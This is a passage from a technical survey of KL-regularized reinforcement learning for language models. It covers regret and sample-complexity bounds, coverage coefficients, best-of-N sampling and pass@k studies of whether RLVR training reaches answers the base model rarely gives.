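| 10 | 640 | 53 billion | 2 × 10⁴³ |

The KL-UCB column would be larger for comparisons, so the columns don't match exactly in what they measure, but their growth with η clearly differs. Wu and colleagues say it is unclear whether the exponential factor is necessary. A constant could replace it once every reward error is below about 1/η, as in the analysis of two-stage sampling, but the greedy learner has no initial phase that guarantees such accuracy on rare responses.

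Their simulations used linear models with 5-dimensional contexts and 6 fixed actions, averaged over 5 runs. At η = 1, greedy sampling had a regret curve similar to those of methods with various degrees of optimism, but ended with slightly higher regret. Greedy sampling also converged at η = 2 and η = 3. These experiments support the claim that greedy sampling works when the penalty is strong, but they provide little evidence about the exponential factor e^(2η), which is about 66 million times as large at η = 10 (β = 0.1) as at η = 1.

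### Zero-sum games

The game between two policies is a special case of a zero-sum game with KL penalties. Nayak, Yang and colleagues (2025) study such games, with and without changing states, in *Achieving Logarithmic Regret in KL-Regularized Zero-Sum Markov Games*. Their algorithms sample from best responses to an opponent and add optimistic bonuses. They prove one regret bound that is logarithmic in T and proportional to η, and another of order √T that does not depend on the penalty strength.

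*Offline Two-Player Zero-Sum Markov Games with KL Regularization* (2026) considers fixed data and uses the same identity as the one-player theory. At each state, a strategy's loss against a fixed opponent equals 1/η times its KL divergence from the best response to that opponent. This identity leads to a fast rate without pessimism.

At each state, a strategy's loss against a fixed opponent equals 1/η times its KL divergence from the best response to that opponent. This identity leads to a fast rate without pessimism.

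### What replaces the coverage coefficient

KL-UCB does not need π0 to cover the good responses because its bonus provides coverage by making the policy give uncertain responses more often. The eluder dimension limits how long this exploration can take. For linear rewards, and for a single prompt with K unrelated rewards, d_R is of the same order as the smallest possible value of the reward-based coefficient D², up to a factor of log T. In both cases, the learner incurs about as much regret as if π0 were the best possible sampling distribution.

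However, d_R multiplies the 1/ε term, so it increases the number of ratings needed at every level of accuracy, whereas D² in two-stage sampling affects only the first batch. The table compares the number of ratings for η = 10, d = 10 and a poorly designed π0 with D² = 10,000, leaving out constants and the common factor log N_R.

| Target loss ε | Two-stage sampling | KL-UCB |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1,001,000 | 117,000 |
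| 0.001 | 1,010,000 | 1,420,000 |
| 0.00001 | 2,000,000 | 191,000,000 |

KL-UCB needs fewer ratings than two-stage sampling when the target is loose and coverage is poor. Two-stage sampling needs fewer when the target is strict, because the size of its second batch does not depend on the dimension. The KL-UCB bound contains no coverage coefficient, but it is useless for text if the reward class is so rich that d_R approaches the number of possible responses.

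Greedy sampling keeps the eluder dimension and adds the exponential factor. Because it comes from the ratio bound, that factor is a worst-case coverage coefficient. Wu and colleagues' result for fixed data makes the substitution easy to see. For Bradley-Terry preferences, it requires

6·η·e^(2η+1)·C·log(N_R/δ)/ε

comparisons, where C measures how well the dataset covers pairs of responses from π0. They call this single-policy coverage, but the policy in question is π0, whereas C* concerns the optimal policy. If the data come from π0 itself, C is 1, and e^(2η+1) does the work of a coverage coefficient. (The proof could use e^η in place of e^(2η), because only one of the two responses in each pair changes policy.) At η = 5, e^(2η) is about 22,000, but C* in the three-response example is only 29.5.

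Neither method has to find excellent responses that π0 almost never gives. If π0 gives a response once in 10²⁰ samples and η = 5, the optimal policy π* gives it at most 148 times as often, so a learner that never sees it loses almost nothing. Poor coverage of this kind lowers the value of π*, and regularized regret does not include this loss because it is measured relative to π*.

### K responses with unrelated rewards

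The regret bound for KL-UCB multiplies d_R by log N_R, and the general lower bound of order η·log N_R/ε leaves open whether both factors are necessary. Ji and colleagues answer this question for the simplest case, with one prompt and K responses whose rewards are unrelated. In this case both factors are of order K·log T, so the general theorem gives regret of order η·K²·log²T, and Ji and colleagues reduce the K² to K.

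Their version of KL-UCB estimates each reward by the average of its ratings and adds a bonus of √(2·log(TK/δ)/N) for a response with N ratings. It clips the result to the range from 0 to 1 before computing the tilted policy. With high probability, regret is at most of order

- η·K·log²T if η ≤ √(T/K),
- √(KT·log T) if η ≥ √(T/K),

leaving out logarithms of K and 1/δ.

The condition η ≤ √(T/K) is the same as T ≥ η²·K. Estimating one reward to within 1/η takes about η² ratings, so estimating all K rewards that accurately takes roughly η²·K. With fewer rounds, the learner effectively faces an ordinary bandit problem. For T = 10⁵ and η = 50, the logarithmic regime requires K to be at most 10⁵/2,500 = 40. With η = 10, the limit is 1,000 responses. In the three-response example, with η = 5, the logarithmic regime begins after about 75 rounds. These calculations leave open how to count K for a language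 model, which can write an enormous number of strings.

The proof for the logarithmic regime starts from the optimism bound, by which regret is at most of order η·log(KT/δ)·X, where X is the sum over rounds of the average of 1/N under the policy played. If we instead sum 1/N over the responses the learner actually samples, each response contributes 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + ..., for a total of order K·log T.

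X is an average over what the learner might have sampled, so the actual total can differ from it by chance. The standard inequality bounds this difference only by order √T, which is too large for a logarithmic rate. Ji and colleagues instead use Freedman's inequality, which gives a tighter bound when the variance is small. Here the total variance is at most X, because 1/N never exceeds 1. Since X is itself random, they apply the inequality separately for each possible size of X (up to 2, up to 4, up to 8 and so on), which they call a peeling argument. A million rounds require only about 20 cases. The argument shows that X is at most of order K·log T plus √X, again up to logarithms, so X itself is at most of order K·log T.

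For larger η, the proof uses the older decomposition and sums 1/√N instead of 1/N. By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, the sum over K responses is at most of order √(KT).

The threshold describes only how the bounds grow, so the constants can change which bound is smaller. For K = 4, T = 10⁶, η = 5 and δ = 0.05, η is far below the threshold of 500, which favors the logarithmic bound. But with the constants from the proofs, the logarithmic bound is about 348,000 and the square-root bound is about 107,000. The logarithmic bound becomes smaller only between 10 million and 100 million rounds.

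### Why the two regimes are unavoidable

Ji and colleagues also prove lower bounds that nearly match their upper bound. When η is at least √(T/K) and K is at least 9, every algorithm has regret of order at least √(KT)/log K on some problem. When η is at most √(T/K), every algorithm has regret of order at least η·K·log(T/η²K) on some problem. Well inside the logarithmic regime, the upper bound exceeds the second lower bound by a factor of log T. They conjecture that this gap arises mainly because their upper bound has to hold with high probability in all T rounds at once.

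The argument for large η is close to the classical one. Let π0 be uniform, and give the first response a reward of Δ and the others a reward of 0. Over T rounds, there is at least one other response that the learner tries at most T/(K − 1) times on average. Raise that response's reward to 2Δ. If Δ is of order √(K/T), the learner has too few ratings of that response to detect the change reliably. Its regret is then of order Δ per round in at least one of the two problems, for a total of order √(KT).

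When η is small, the same construction gives a much weaker result. The penalty keeps every good policy close to uniform, so the response in question has a probability of only about 1/K. A mistake about it adds about η·Δ²/K to the regret per round, and the total regret is of order η, without the factor K.

Ji and colleagues therefore make half the responses uncertain, with a reward of either 1/2 + Δ or 1/2 − Δ, and give the rest a reward of 1/2. After t rounds, the learner has about t/K ratings per response, which is too few to distinguish the two possible rewards when Δ is of order √(K/t). A constant fraction of the K responses therefore remain undetermined, and each adds about η·Δ²/K to the regret in round t, for a total of about η·K/t. Summing from round η²·K to round T gives a regret of about η·K·log(T/(η²·K)).

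The hardest gap shrinks as t grows, but a lower bound must use a single set of problems for all rounds. Ji and colleagues solve this by drawing the rewards from a continuous range. They can divide this range into pairs of rewards separated by the hardest gap for any given round, so the same distribution of problems is difficult throughout.

### A simulation of the transition

Ji and colleagues ran KL-UCB with K = 4 arms, a uniform π0 and T = 10⁶ rounds. The rewards were Δ, 2Δ, 0 and 0, and η was 5, 20, 100, 500 or infinite (no penalty). For each η, they tried many values of Δ and recorded the largest regret across them at each round. Without a penalty, the regret curve on logarithmic axes had a slope of 1/2 after the first 100 rounds, consistent with √T regret. With a penalty, the slope decreased over time, and more so for smaller η.

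This agrees with the theory, in which the logarithmic regime starts at about η²·K rounds: 100 for η = 5, 1,600 for η = 20, 40,000 for η = 100 and the full million for η = 500. The test is less demanding for small η, where the penalty is strong. The rewards follow the construction behind the √(KT) lower bound, and the theory predicts that such problems are too easy to produce the worst regret under a strong penalty. K was the same in every run, so the simulation does not test whether regret grows in proportion to K.

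A second simulation, with five responses and random rewards, tracked the learned policy. At η = 2 the policy stayed near π0 and converged to the regularized optimum. As η increased to 10 and 50, it moved towards always giving the highest-reward response.

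## How many responses the learner effectively chooses among

A language model with a vocabulary of 10⁵ tokens can write (10⁵)²⁰⁰ = 10¹⁰⁰⁰ different texts of 200 tokens. If each text is a separate action with an unrelated reward, the number of actions K is 10¹⁰⁰⁰, and the bounds of Ji and colleagues give no useful guarantee. With η = 10, logarithmic regret would begin after about η²·K = 10¹⁰⁰² rounds. Developers fine-tune models with far less feedback, so K must be the wrong number for the bound. The right number depends on how concentrated π0 is, how far a judgement on one text applies to others, and how often π0 gives a good response.

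### Why the bound fails when every text is new

KL-UCB's regret bound for K responses relies on the same responses being sampled repeatedly. The first sample of a response adds 1 to the bound, and each later sample of it adds less than the one before. If nearly every sampled response is new, T rounds add about T, so the bound grows linearly in T.

The algorithm also stops learning, because its bonus grows with K and it clips each optimistic estimate at 1. For K = 10¹⁰⁰⁰, T = 10⁶ and δ = 0.05, each text's bonus stays above 1 until that text has more than 4,600 ratings. If ratings are never negative, every text's estimate is 1 until some text passes that count. The tilted policy for a constant reward is π0, so the learner keeps playing π0. The lower bounds of Ji and colleagues also grow with K, so a better algorithm would not solve the problem.

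The KL penalty alone doesn't reduce the number of responses the learner effectively chooses among. If π0 were uniform over 10¹⁰⁰⁰ texts and η = 5, π* could make each text at most 148 times as likely as under π0, so it would still spread its probability over at least 10¹⁰⁰⁰/148 of them.

### Concentration in the reference policy

A real π0 is far from uniform, and the penalty lets the learner ignore texts that π0 rarely produces. Suppose a group of texts has total probability q under π0. Even if every text in the group has reward 1 and all others have reward 0, π* gives the group a probability of only q·e^η/(1 − q + q·e^η). With η = 5 and q = 0.0001, this is about 1.5 percent, and the best policy that never produces these texts loses at most 0.003. The learner can therefore restrict itself to the texts that make up 99.99 percent of π0's output.

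If the prompt is a multiple-choice question and the model answers with a single letter, there might be only four responses. For longer answers the number is enormous, even if π0 is very predictable. If π0 is as uncertain at each position as a choice among 1.1 equally likely tokens, there are 1.1²⁰⁰, or about 190 million, typical texts of 200 tokens. With two equally likely tokens at each position, there are about 10⁶⁰.

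A weaker penalty means the learner can ignore fewer texts. With η = 10, the ignored texts must have a total probability below about 7 in 10 million under the reference policy for π* to give them no more than 1.5 percent.

### Judgements that apply to more than one text

The number of texts matters much less if the reward class connects them, as a linear class does through shared features.

*Outcome-based Exploration for LLM Reasoning* (2025) studies a different kind of structure, in which K reasoning traces lead to only m final answers. Even though many traces end in the same answer, for any algorithm there is a problem on which regret is at least of order min(T, K), however small m is. For example, if only one trace leads to the correct answer and the learner cannot recognize that trace in advance, it has to try the traces one by one.

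The paper recovers the usual regret bound for m actions by also assuming that learning from one trace generalizes to others with the same answer. The learner then needs one exploration bonus per answer rather than one per trace. This result is about ordinary regret, but the same issue arises with a KL penalty. Putting texts into a few groups helps only if the learner can use the groups to predict rewards or to choose what to sample next.

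### When good responses are rare

Even if there are only two groups of responses, good and bad, the good group may be hard to reach. The following calculation does not come from any of the papers, but it uses only the formula for π*. Suppose that good responses have reward 1 and a total probability of p under π0, and that all other responses have reward 0. Then π* gives a good response with probability

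p·e^η / (1 − p + p·e^η).

This exceeds one half only when η is greater than ln((1 − p)/p).

| Probability p of a good response under π0 | η at which π* gives one half the time | Equivalent β | Ratio of π* to π0 at that η | Probability under π* at η = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻² | 4.6 | 0.22 | 50 | 99.6% |
| 10⁻⁶ | 13.8 | 0.072 | 500,000 | 2.2% |
| 10⁻¹² | 27.6 | 0.036 | 5 × 10¹¹ | 0.000002% |

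The required η grows only with the logarithm of 1/p, but e^η has to reach about 1/p, and many of the guarantees for KL-regularized learning contain either e^η or a coverage coefficient that can be nearly as large. In this example, C* is 1/(2p) at the threshold, so a learner with fixed data from π0 may need a number of ratings proportional to 1/p. The factor e^(2η) in the bound for greedy sampling is about 1/p². The first batch in two-stage sampling is of order η²·D², and D² is 1/p even if the learner knows which responses belong to the same group. For p = 10⁻⁶, that batch is about 190 million ratings, ignoring constants.

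If bad responses have a reward of 0.5 instead of 0, the required η doubles, because only the gap in reward matters.

KL-UCB can avoid needing this many ratings if its reward class already sorts responses into the two groups. Some ratings of ordinary responses establish that their reward is low, while the optimistic estimate for the other group stays high. KL-UCB then gives the other group more probability, even before sampling any response from it.

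The reward class reduces the number of human judgements, but the learner still needs a lot of computation to generate one of those rare responses. Rejection sampling at the threshold η accepts only a fraction 2p of the draws from π0, even when its target is the true tilted policy. When p = 10⁻⁶, that means about 500,000 draws for each accepted response.

### One exact text and a set of good answers

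In this calculation, p is the total probability of all good responses. A single text can be extremely rare even when good answers are common. If π0 gives each token of a particular 200-token solution a probability of 0.9, it writes that exact text only about 7 times in 10 billion samples, but many other texts may solve the same problem.

Suppose there are a million good responses, each with probability 10⁻⁸ under π0, so that together they have probability 1 percent. With η = 5, π* produces a good response about 60 percent of the time, and each good response is about 60 times as likely as under π0. If only one of the million is good, η has to exceed 18.4 before π* produces it half the time. So C* can be moderate when many responses are equally good, even if each is very rare.

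The learner may still need a lot of feedback to find those answers. In an unrestricted reward class, D² is still at least 10⁸, because the learner can't infer anything about the other good texts from a rating of one. The larger set helps only if the reward class is restricted so that a rating of one solution is evidence about others.

The ratio of π* to π0 for a text is the product of the ratios for its tokens. If π* makes every token of a 200-token text 10 percent more likely, the whole text becomes about 190 million times as likely. If it doubles the probability of every token, the ratio is about 10⁶⁰. The KL penalty rules out changes this large at ordinary values of η. With η = 10 and rewards between 0 and 1, the ratio for the whole text is at most about 22,000, so the geometric mean increase per token is at most about 5 percent for 200 tokens and 1 percent for 1,000 tokens.

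### Coverage as a limit on computation

The distinction between ratings and samples is central to *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?* (Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi, 2025). The paper measures data efficiency by the number of responses the learner submits for a rating, and computational efficiency by the number it draws from a model, including those it discards without a rating.

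Like Kim and colleagues, they consider policies π_θ that tilt π0 by a linear reward θ·φ(x,a) with d features. This class includes π*. The learner doesn't know a response's features until it draws that response. A "weak" sampling oracle lets it draw only from π0. A "strong" oracle also lets it draw from π_θ for any θ it chooses, though this may be hard in practice.

Their main lower bound holds even with the strong oracle. For a target loss and failure probability of 1/4, with rewards between 0 and 1 and Y possible responses, there are problems on which any algorithm needs either at least Y/8 ratings or at least on the order of

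min(C*, e^(η/2), e^(d/(2η²)))

draws. The third term is no smaller than the second when d is at least η³.

The proof uses a single prompt with one good response, which is hidden from the learner. π0 gives the hidden response with a small probability p, gives the same worthless response the rest of the time, and never gives any of the others. The hidden response has reward 1 and a feature vector θ* that points in a random direction. All other responses have reward 0 and a feature vector of zero.

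A learner can look for the hidden response in three ways:

- It can draw from π0, which takes about 1/p draws.
- It can draw from π_θ and hope that θ points towards θ*. In many dimensions almost all directions are nearly perpendicular to θ*, so a random choice hardly raises the probability of the hidden response. The chance that θ·θ* exceeds 1/η is at most e^(−d/(2η²)).
- It can submit an arbitrary response for a rating, but each guess succeeds with probability of only about 1/Y.

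For example, let p = 10⁻⁶ and η = 27.6, which is twice the threshold in the earlier table. The optimal policy gives the hidden response almost every time and has value J ≈ 0.5. A learner that never finds the response has value at most about 0. If d is at least 21,000, finding it takes on the order of a million draws.

Almost every draw is the same worthless response, so the learner can discard the copies and request a rating only when it sees new features. It therefore does not need a million ratings, and poor coverage can increase computation without increasing the amount of feedback. The lower bound assumes that the learner discovers good responses by sampling. If an expert writes a good answer for the learner, as InstructGPT's contractors did in the supervised stage, the learner no longer has to find it by chance.

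Standard online DPO requests ratings for all the responses it samples, so the number of ratings it needs grows with the number of samples. Foster and colleagues cite an earlier result that online DPO can need at least on the order of min(C*, e^η) ratings even when d is constant. XPO adds an exploration bonus to the DPO objective and needs only about d²/ε² ratings, regardless of coverage, but no one knew whether a learner could optimize XPO's objective efficiently.

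### SpannerSampling

Foster and colleagues propose an algorithm, SpannerSampling, that discards uninformative samples before collecting ratings. It uses only the weak oracle, so every response starts as a draw from π0.

In the first phase, the algorithm collects a small set of informative pairs:

1. Take a prompt and repeatedly draw two responses from π0.
2. Compute the difference between their feature vectors, and measure how uncertain the reward of this difference is, given the pairs collected so far.
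3. If the uncertainty is below a threshold, discard the pair without a rating.
4. Otherwise, ask for ratings of both responses, add them to the dataset, and move to the next prompt.

In d dimensions, only a limited number of pairs can exceed the threshold, because each one reduces the uncertainty in its direction. The number of ratings therefore stays bounded however many pairs the algorithm draws. Drawing more pairs makes the dataset less likely to miss a feature that matters under π*.

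In the second phase, the algorithm fits a linear reward to all the data and uses it to tilt π0. It compares each candidate with a second response from π0, and sets the estimated difference in reward to zero if it is still too uncertain. It draws the next response from this truncated policy by rejection sampling, gets ratings for both responses, and fits the reward again. At the end, it returns a random policy from this phase.

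Truncation is necessary because a wrong reward estimate could raise the probability of an obscure response far more than π* would, making rejection sampling very slow. After truncation, the ratio of the learner's policy to π0 is at most of order C* for most prompts. KL-UCB adds a bonus to uncertain responses, whereas SpannerSampling can ignore them because its first phase has already searched for the ones that matter.

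For rewards between 0 and 1 and a target loss ε below 1/η, SpannerSampling needs on the order of

- η·d²/ε ratings,
- C*·η²·(number of ratings)² draws from π0,

leaving out logarithms. The number of ratings grows at the fast rate and does not depend on C*. This is the same order as KL-UCB's bound for linear rewards, because d_R and log N_R are then both of order d. The loss in the proof is again η times a squared reward error under the policy that supplies the data, plus terms for anything the first phase missed.

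The algorithm is computationally efficient only in the sense that its guarantee is polynomial. With η = 10, d = 10 and ε = 0.01, the formulas give 100,000 ratings and 10¹²·C* draws, ignoring constants and logarithms. The algorithm also needs C*, or an upper bound on it, to set up its rejection sampler.

Even after training, the final policy still has to draw from π0 repeatedly until it accepts a response, which takes up to about C* draws times a logarithmic factor. In the three-response example, with C* = 29.5 and 1,000 rounds in the second phase, the paper's settings allow up to about 116,000 draws for a single response. Exact rejection sampling from π* accepts about one draw in 29.

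Foster and colleagues prove that a better training objective cannot avoid this extra sampling in the worst case if the learner collects all its ratings on responses from policies π_θ in the class. Under a standard conjecture about the difficulty of logic problems, no such algorithm can both keep the number of ratings polynomial in d, η and 1/ε and run in time polynomial in d, e^η and 1/ε. This result covers XPO and other methods that explore by changing the training loss.

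The proof encodes a logic puzzle in the features. A policy π_θ almost always gives a useless response unless θ represents a good solution to the puzzle, so finding an informative policy is as hard as solving the puzzle. SpannerSampling avoids the puzzle because its truncated policies lie outside the class. The result does not imply that such puzzles arise when developers fine-tune real models.

### Exploring part of a response at a time

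Token ratios multiply over a response, so searching for good tokens could be much easier than searching for good whole responses. Suppose a correct answer requires 40 choices and π0 makes each one correctly half the time, so that it writes the whole answer about once in 10¹² samples. A policy that always writes this answer only has to double the probability of the right token at each of those choices.

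Foster and colleagues therefore define a token-level coverage coefficient, the largest ratio of π* to π0 for any next token after any partial response. It can be at most 2 even when C* is at least 2^H for responses of H tokens. Their multi-turn version of SpannerSampling uses an amount of computation polynomial in this smaller coefficient and in the number of ratings, which is itself polynomial in d, H and 1/ε, among other quantities.

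The algorithm works backwards from the last token. It learns how to continue partial responses before it evaluates earlier tokens, because the value of an early token depends on how good the best continuation is. At each position, it keeps a small set of partial responses whose features are informative. It can return to any of them because a language model can continue from any prefix.

This requires a stronger assumption than before. At every position, the adjustment that turns π0's next-token probabilities into those of π* must be a linear function of the features, up to normalization. A reward that is linear in the features of the whole text does not guarantee this, because the value of a token also depends on what can follow it. In the example with 40 choices, the features of a partial answer would have to distinguish good beginnings from bad ones. Otherwise, a token-level ratio of 2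 does not help.

Foster and colleagues describe the multi-turn theorem as a proof of concept, because its dependence on the other quantities is much worse than SpannerSampling's. The method also works with longer steps, such as one lemma of a proof at a time.

### Best-of-N sampling

Best-of-N sampling can also search π0's responses, without training a new policy. It draws N responses to a prompt, scores them with a reward model, and returns the highest-scoring one. If the reward model is perfect and good responses have probability p under π0, the method returns a good response with probability 1 − (1 − p)^N. This probability reaches one half at N ≈ 0.69/p, which is 69 samples for p = 10⁻² and about 690,000 for p = 10⁻⁶. To keep this probability fixed as p shrinks, N must grow like 1/p, just as e^η must for the KL-regularized optimum.

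An imperfect reward model adds a second constraint. In *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, Huang, Block and colleagues (2025) measure how far the true reward falls short of that of a comparison policy π, with no KL term. They use the reward model's root-mean-square error under π0 for the given prompt, ε_RM, and two coverage coefficients. C_max is the largest value of π(a|x)/π0(a|x), and C_avg is the average of this ratio over responses drawn from π. When π = π*, C_max equals C*.

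For rewards between 0 and 1, and leaving out constants, best-of-N has a shortfall of at most

- exp(−N/C_max) + √N·ε_RM when N is at least C_max,
- C_avg·log(1/ε_RM)/N + √N·ε_RM when N is at least of order C_avg·log(1/ε_RM).

In both bounds, the first term falls as N grows, because a larger sample is more likely to contain a response as good as one from π. The second term comes from errors in the reward model. Best-of-N can make a response at most N times as likely as it is under π0, so the reward model's mean squared error on the responses Best-of-N selects is at most N·ε_RM², and its average error on them is at most √N·ε_RM.

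Suppose good responses have probability p = 0.01 under π0, and the comparison policy gives only good responses, in the same proportions as π0. Each good response is then 1/p times as likely under the comparison policy as under π0, so both coefficients are 100. With ε_RM = 0.01, the first bound is about 0.47 at N = 100 and 0.22 at N = 400, but it rises to 1.0 at N = 10,000, where it guarantees nothing. Even with an average error this small, the reward model can give the maximum reward to worthless responses that make up 1 in 10,000 of π0's samples. A sample of 10,000 contains at least one of them about 63 percent of the time, and best-of-N may return it.

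Huang and colleagues prove that this decline occurs on some problems, where the loss grows like √N·ε_RM. They also show that when C_avg is at least 16, no method that relies on the same reward model can guarantee a shortfall below ¼·√C_avg·ε_RM. Best-of-N matches this rate, up to a logarithmic factor, if C_max is close to C_avg and the developer chooses N well. If only C_avg is small, its best general guarantee shrinks more slowly, as ε_RM^(2/3).

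Their alternative, InferenceTimePessimism, uses the chi-squared penalty. It draws N responses and calculates a cutoff from their scores. It then weights each response in proportion to how far its score exceeds the cutoff, gives zero weight to those below it, and chooses one by rejection sampling. A separate penalty setting limits how far the method can raise the probability of a rare response, however many samples it draws. With the right setting, the shortfall is of order √C_avg·ε_RM, and the number of samples is of order √C_avg/ε_RM, up to logarithms. That number is about 1,000 in the example with p = 0.01.

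By comparison, rejection sampling from the KL-tilted policy may need on the order of e^η draws. Huang and colleagues also cite earlier work showing that the KL-tilted policy can fail to reach the same guarantee however strong the penalty is. That result does not contradict the fast rates, because it concerns true reward and the fast rates are for the regularized objective.

The experiments tested the two methods on school math (GSM8K), harder math (MATH), and math and chemistry questions from MMLU. For each prompt, smaller samples were drawn repeatedly from a pool of 20,000 generated responses. The table shows the percentage improvement in accuracy over Phi-3-Mini, a small language model, for two of the four reward models. Best-of-N used 8,192 samples.

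| Task | Reward model | Best-of-N | InferenceTimePessimism |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | OASST (1.4B) | −5.6 | 0.9 |
| GSM8K | ArmoRM (7B) | 13.1 | 12.4 |
| MATH | OASST (1.4B) | 3.3 | 3.4 |
| MATH | ArmoRM (7B) | 21.7 | 26.7 |

With the smallest reward model, best-of-N was less accurate on GSM8K than a single sample from the original model. In the other three rows, the reported uncertainty ranges of the two methods overlap, even for the 5-point difference on MATH. The comparison also favors InferenceTimePessimism, because the researchers chose its best penalty setting but kept N fixed for best-of-N. A smaller N might have avoided the decline on GSM8K.

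These tasks mark each final answer as right or wrong. The optimal policy closest to π0 therefore raises the probability of every correct response by the same factor. This makes C_avg equal to C_max, so in theory a well-chosen N should be nearly optimal. Huang and colleagues expect a larger difference when the score also depends on whether the reasoning is correct, but they did not test this.

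## Coverage measured in language models

When a program can mark each answer right or wrong, coverage of the optimal policy π* at a given η depends only on the probability p that π0 answers each prompt correctly. Every correct response is e^η/(1 − p + p·e^η) times as likely under π* as under π0, and this ratio never exceeds 1/p. Researchers can therefore measure C* on such tasks by sampling from π0 to estimate p, as long as p is not too small.

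### Repeated sampling

The standard measure is pass@k, the probability that at least one of k samples is correct. For a prompt on which each sample is correct with probability p, it equals 1 − (1 − p)^k. To estimate it, researchers draw n samples, count the correct ones, and calculate the share of all possible groups of k samples that include at least one correct answer. With 2 correct answers among 100 samples, pass@10 is about 19 percent. Benchmarks report the average over prompts, so pass@1 is the average of p, and the way pass@k rises with k reflects how much p varies between prompts.

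In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) drew up to 10,000 samples per problem. Gemma-2B, a model with 2 billion parameters, solved 0.02 percent of the programming problems in CodeContests with one sample and 7.1 percent with 10,000. If a single sample had the same chance of success on every problem, 10,000 samples would have solved about 86 percent of them, so the successes must come from a small share of the problems. Eight models from the Pythia family solved none of the problems, even with 10,000 samples per problem. Brown and colleagues suspect that Pythia's training data contained too little code.

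Coverage was much better on the MATH benchmark, where Llama-3-8B-Instruct solved 82.9 percent of problems with 100 samples and 98.4 percent with 10,000. But MATH checks only the final answer, so lucky guesses count as successes. Such guesses probably explain part of the 57 percent that Pythia-160M, a tiny model, reached with 10,000 samples.

Good coverage also helps less when no program can pick out the correct answers. When Brown and colleagues used majority voting or reward models to choose among Llama's answers on MATH, going from 100 to 10,000 samples raised the best accuracy only from 40.5 to 41.4 percent.

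Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested newer models in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. Before any reinforcement learning, Qwen2.5-7B solved 34.5 percent of 500 MATH problems with one sample per problem and 96.2 percent with 256. On 821 harder problems from Omni-MATH, the figures were 10.2 percent and 69.1 percent.

A model may still be able to produce a correct answer to a problem it hasn't solved in any of its samples. If p is the probability that a sample is correct, then after 256 failures we can be 95 percent confident only that p is below about 1.2 percent. After 10,000 failures, the limit is about 0.03 percent. We can't tell from the samples whether p is just below the limit or 10^−50, and the difference is enormous for a learner that has to find the answer by sampling.

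The estimates also depend on the sampling settings. Yue and colleagues sampled at a temperature of 0.6 and, at each step, kept only the most likely tokens that together had 95 percent of the probability. The low temperature favors likely tokens and the cutoff removes unlikely ones, so the estimates describe a sharpened version of the base model. The KL penalty measures distance from the unsharpened π0, under which p may differ.

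### Whether training reaches answers the base model rarely gives

If reinforcement learning only increases the frequency of answers that the base model already gives, a trained model should outperform its base model at small k and have no advantage at large k. Yue and colleagues tested this for reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which a program checks each answer and gives a reward of 1 or 0. They compared base models with trained versions on mathematics, coding and visual reasoning. The largest k was between 128 and 1,024, depending on the benchmark.

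The trained models solved more problems at k = 1, but the base models caught up and usually overtook them at larger k. On the Minerva mathematics benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9 percentage points more problems than its trained version at k = 128. On the 30 problems of AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, Qwen2.5-7B solved 23, including all 19 that its trained version solved.

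Lucky guesses don't seem to explain this. The researchers read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest solvable GSM8K problems, those that models answered correctly less than 5 percent of the time. For the base model, 24 of 25 such problems had at least one answer with valid reasoning, compared with 23 of 25 for the trained model.

In a separate experiment, the researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B on 2,000 Omni-MATH problems using group relative policy optimization (GRPO) without its KL term. GRPO scores each response against others to the same prompt. The table gives the percentage of problems solved.

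| Training steps | Training problems, pass@1 | Training problems, pass@256 | Test problems, pass@1 | Test problems, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9 | 67.2 | 10.2 | 69.1 |
| 150 | 26.1 | 66.3 | 25.1 | 68.3 |
| 300 | 33.6 | 65.3 | 27.1 | 66.6 |
| 450 | 42.5 | 64.3 | 28.3 | 63.9 |

The loss of coverage was small at first and grew with training. After 150 steps it was about 7 of the 821 test problems, which could be chance, and after 450 steps it was about 43. Some other algorithms lost no coverage in shorter runs. Reinforce++, for example, reached a pass@256 of 69.7 percent on the test problems, slightly above the base model, so the claim that base models consistently score higher at large k is too strong.

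*The Invisible Leash?* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar imbalance. Across its benchmarks combined, more questions lost a verified success than gained one.

With rewards of 0 and 1, the KL-regularized optimum π* is at least as likely as π0 to answer correctly on every prompt, so exact optimization would never lower pass@k on any problem. Even without a KL penalty, the best policy would answer correctly wherever it can. These losses in pass@k must therefore come from how training works in practice, for example from limited samples or from updates for one prompt that change the answers to another.

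*When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) offers an explanation for coverage losses based on limited samples. In its simplified model, training can settle on a common wrong approach before sampling the rare correct one. Coverage losses should then be concentrated on problems the base model solves only occasionally, since it has little coverage to lose on problems it never solves.

The table also shows how far the trained model was from optimal. Without a KL penalty, the optimal policy would solve at least the 69.1 percent of test problems for which the base model found an answer, but the trained model solved 28.3 percent on its first try. Its loss is therefore at least 0.41. Even on the training problems, its loss is at least 0.25.

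### Evidence that training extends the model's reach

Longer training can bring large gains, but the usual measure doesn't show where they come from. In *Scaling Up RL*, Liu, Diao and colleagues (2025) at NVIDIA trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model in eight consecutive runs, using about 16,000 GPU hours. They reported average improvements of 14.7 percent on mathematics, 13.9 percent on coding and 54.8 percent on logic puzzles.

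These are averages over 16 samples per problem, which is the same as pass@1 when answers are scored right or wrong, so they don't establish that the model can solve problems it never solved before. Part of the gain on puzzles came from formatting, because the original model put its answers in the wrong kind of tag and so failed even simple arithmetic tasks. A correctly formatted answer can be very rare under π0 and still be easy to learn, because the same correction works for every prompt. The trained model often made little progress on harder puzzle categories.

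*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) gives more direct evidence by retesting the problems the base model failed to solve in 256 samples after each pass through the training data. Some became solvable, both in a mathematics validation set and in a separate benchmark, while other problems that had been solvable no longer were. Restricting the updates to one group of problems raised pass@256 above the base model's on difficult benchmarks.

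A base model that fails 256 times on a problem may still be able to solve it, though the paper describes the initially unsolved problems as ones the base model cannot reach at all. If p is 1 in 1,000, the model fails 256 times in a row about 77 percent of the time, and a second set of 256 samples includes a correct answer about 23 percent of the time. So some problems would seem to become solvable without any training. A second set of samples from the base model is the right baseline for judging the gain.

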